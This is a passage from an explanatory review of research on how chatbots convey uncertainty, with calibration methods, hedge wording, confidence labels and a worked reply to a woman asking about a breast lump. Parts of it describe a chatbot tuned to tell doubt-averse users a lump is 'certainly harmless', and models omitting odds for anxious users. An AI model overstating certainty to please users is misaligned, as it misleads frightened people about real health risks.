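1. The model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and another AI model merged them into one, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the merged paragraph would say roughly that. Llama 2 then learned to write such paragraphs itself.
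2. A reader, played by other AI models, read each new paragraph and gave probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. A reader who gave it 50% produced a reward of −0.69, and one who gave it 5% produced −3.00.

On trivia questions, the reader's calibration error was 0.108, compared with 0.367 with a version trained only to be factually correct. Accuracy was about the same, at 64.7% and 63.3%. Tests with human readers gave similar results, although the researchers told these readers to ignore anything they already knew. On biomedical questions, which the training had not covered, the error fell from 0.620 to 0.342, which is still large.

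The result was sometimes unpleasant to read. In one sample paragraph about the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model gave confidence levels of 75%, 50% and 90% for successive claims, then said it was "uncertain" about one fact and "certain" of another. A frightened person might struggle to find the uncertainty that mattered among so many.

### Prompts that make hedges match a model's own doubt

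Retraining a model is expensive, and most people who build services on a commercial model can only give it instructions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested how much instructions can achieve. For each claim in an answer, they compared how decisive it sounded with how consistently the model supported it in 20 further attempts. A claim that sounds completely certain but has 60% support has a gap of 0.4. The final score runs from 0 to 1, and wording chosen at random would get about 0.5.

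Without instructions about uncertainty, 16 models had average scores between 0.36 and 0.54, and many answers sounded almost fully certain even when the model was very inconsistent. Simple requests to express uncertainty helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues then had AI models write more elaborate instructions, which described the chatbot as good at judging its own confidence and gave examples of hedges. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o-Mini scored 0.75 with these instructions, compared with 0.57 with a simple request. The largest improvement in any test was 61%, and accuracy changed little.

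Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. This is encouraging because raters often give hedged answers lower scores. But both sets of instructions asked the model to express uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer well-placed hedges to no hedges.

Matching an answer's wording to the model's own doubt can conflict with matching it to the model's accuracy. Two methods designed to match accuracy reduced GPT-4o-Mini's score for matching its own doubt on the same questions from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses training rather than instructions, but matching the model's own doubt more closely would still not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

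### From a good number to a useful sentence

Even a perfectly calibrated model has to put its confidence into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a table of phrases, based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". But averages hide wide disagreement. According to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common.

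*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accounts for this by storing a range of interpretations for each hedge, then having a model rewrite the answer to fit. However, AI models supplied those interpretations, so the method depends on the models reading hedges as people do.

A number avoids some of this vagueness. It can describe the lumps ("About nine in ten lumps like this are harmless") or the chatbot's own confidence ("I'm 90% confident that this is harmless"). People in the sports experiments responded better to the first kind of statement.

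People also need more than a calibrated probability to decide what to do. Someone who is 90% sure of a trivia answer can leave it there, but a 10% chance of cancer is a reason to see a doctor. Calibration scores don't distinguish these cases because they don't measure how harmful a mistake would be.

### Warnings that lower trust without guiding use

Chatbots commonly carry a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* compared this with fuller warnings in an experiment with 500 American adults. 116 participants saw only the disclaimer, while the other 384 first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk with an example of a flawed health answer. Everyone then read the same five health conversations and answered questions about using AI.

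| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Disclaimer only | Fuller warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence about when to use AI for health | 3.97 | 3.85 |

Trust clearly fell, and it fell more when the cards focused on health risks. Confidence fell slightly, but this could be due to chance. Some cards also explained how language models work, but this had no clear effect on either rating. Many participants wrote that they would be careful or check important information, but rarely said what they would check or how.

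Higher confidence might not have been better, though. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted it most and felt surest about when to rely on it. For them, losing confidence might be an improvement. The experiment measured confidence with a single question and didn't test whether people made good decisions.

The warnings made people less inclined to favour a chatbot over web search for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot with or without the warnings. A general warning may therefore have the least effect on people who use chatbots mainly for comfort.

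### Confidence labels

A label on each answer could be more useful than a general warning, since it can vary with the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested such labels on 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and most answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, shown as a text label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

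The labels had little effect. On average, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence 3.77 out of 5, and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer made a detectable difference to trust. Among people who had seen a confidence label, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Warren and colleagues found that a confident mistake reduced trust more than an overcautious right answer did, much as it did for witnesses, and they suggest that labels should err on the side of caution. Unlike the people in the study, a woman who asks an AI about a lump isn't told right away whether the answer was correct.

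Eight people the team interviewed wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took "85% confident" as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so the user wouldn't need to. Another said of a percentage on a health answer, "I would want it to be 100%", a figure the chatbot could not honestly put on the reply about the lump.

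Labels can also apply to particular parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. The display showed uncertainty for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, for individual words, or not at all. Marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more, and scores for each step led them to check fewer outside sources. None of the displays reliably made participants' own answers more accurate.

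One likely reason is that the scores predicted errors poorly. The researchers deliberately used ordinary methods, which are often overconfident about wrong answers. The word scores measured how likely the model was to write each word, and a word in a true statement can score low just because there are several good ways to phrase it. Detailed marks can also look like evidence of careful checking, which might explain why people did less of their own.

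### Fitting the hedge to the reader

A chatbot that knew its reader could avoid some of these misunderstandings. To convey a likelihood of about 90%, it could say "probably" to a woman who takes the word to mean 95%, and "very likely" to one who takes "probably" to mean 60%. Band and colleagues' definition of calibration allows this, since it depends on what a particular reader concludes.

Personalisation could also mean giving each user as much certainty as they like. If the bonus in the earlier illustration had a separate value of s for each user, one who doesn't mind doubt (s = 0) would hear that a lump like hers has a 90% chance of being harmless. One who strongly dislikes doubt (s = 0.2) would hear that it is certainly harmless. The people who find uncertainty hardest to bear would hear least about it, and they may also be the ones who ask most often. A company that earns more when users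 return would have a financial reason to allow this, because people whose worry recurs are likely to ask again.

Many preferences are harmless, such as when a user might want the most important point first, figures instead of words, or no odds at all. A preference becomes a problem when following it changes how likely the reader thinks the bad outcome is. Developers could check for this by asking users how likely they think that outcome is after they read an answer. There seems to be no published test of hedges adapted to individual users, whether or not the adaptation changes that estimate.

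With current memory systems, an assistant might also apply a user's preference in the wrong situation. *Why Bother Me Again?* tested AI assistants on four simulated users with 14 kinds of preference, such as tone and amount of explanation, which could differ between work and private life. Three memory systems that searched past conversations were no better at choosing the right preference than no memory. A fourth, which kept notes in files, did better but applied preferences where they didn't belong. An assistant like that might learn that a user wants short, firm answers about spreadsheets, then answer the same way when she asks about a lump she has found.

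### The reply about the lump, rewritten

The chatbot could answer the woman like this:

> Finding a new lump is frightening, and of course you want to know what it is. Out of a hundred women with a lump like the one you describe, about ninety don't have cancer. I can't tell whether yours is cancer, because a harmless lump and a cancer can sound the same in a description. A doctor can find out by examining you and arranging tests if you need them. I'd recommend calling tomorrow to book an appointment, even if you feel less worried by then. It would also help to mention any other changes in your breast when you call.

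The figure of ninety is still invented, and a real chatbot should give odds only if it has good evidence for them. The time to act should come from medical guidance. The reply is firm about everything the chatbot has grounds for, including the need for an examination. It expresses doubt only about whether this lump is cancer, and explains the reason for that doubt. The opening sentence offers sympathy but makes no claim about the lump. The request about other changes is short because a long list of warning signs could give an anxious person more to check.

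Giving the odds and giving an explanation have the most direct support. Experiments on sports forecasts and official statistics support giving the odds, and one of the two trials that explained normal test results to patients supports giving an explanation. None of these studies tested a chatbot's reply to someone frightened by their own symptom.

The puzzle game that Poelitz and colleagues used partly tests whether it helps to confine doubt to one point. Perfectly placed hedges helped, but the model's own hedges missed some mistakes, and people accepted those mistakes slightly more often than they did without any hedging (62% compared with 56%). Chance could explain the difference. If it is real, hedging one part of an answer makes the rest more believable, so the firm sentences in the reply need to be well founded.

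The evidence for suggesting a next step is mostly indirect. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they also tell people how to respond. But the cancer patients in Leeds whose doctors offered a plan were more anxious a week later. An appointment may therefore get the lump examined without making the wait easier. A definite day might plausibly spare her from deciding again each morning whether to call, but those studies didn't measure that.

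Acknowledging the user's fear may also relieve worry, but training models to be warmer made them less accurate, and models may leave out the odds when users sound anxious, as *Consistent but Miscalibrated* notes. Developers could test for this omission by describing the same lump in a calm message and a frightened one. The replies could differ in tone but should contain the same odds and advice.

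If she asks again an hour later, the chatbot could reply, "I have nothing new to go on, so my answer is the same. Hearing it again might help for a little while, but it can't settle this the way the examination can." This leaves her with some doubt to tolerate, as treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder does, but the idea that limiting reassurance this way would help chatbot users is still largely theoretical. It might also fail in practice. Pan kept measuring his blood pressure after ChatGPT advised him to stop, and a user who dislikes the limit can open a new chat.

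The chatbot also has to distinguish a repeated worry from a new question. A clearer explanation would help if she asked again because she hadn't understood the first answer. If she writes the next day that the skin over the lump has changed, that is new information and she needs a new answer.
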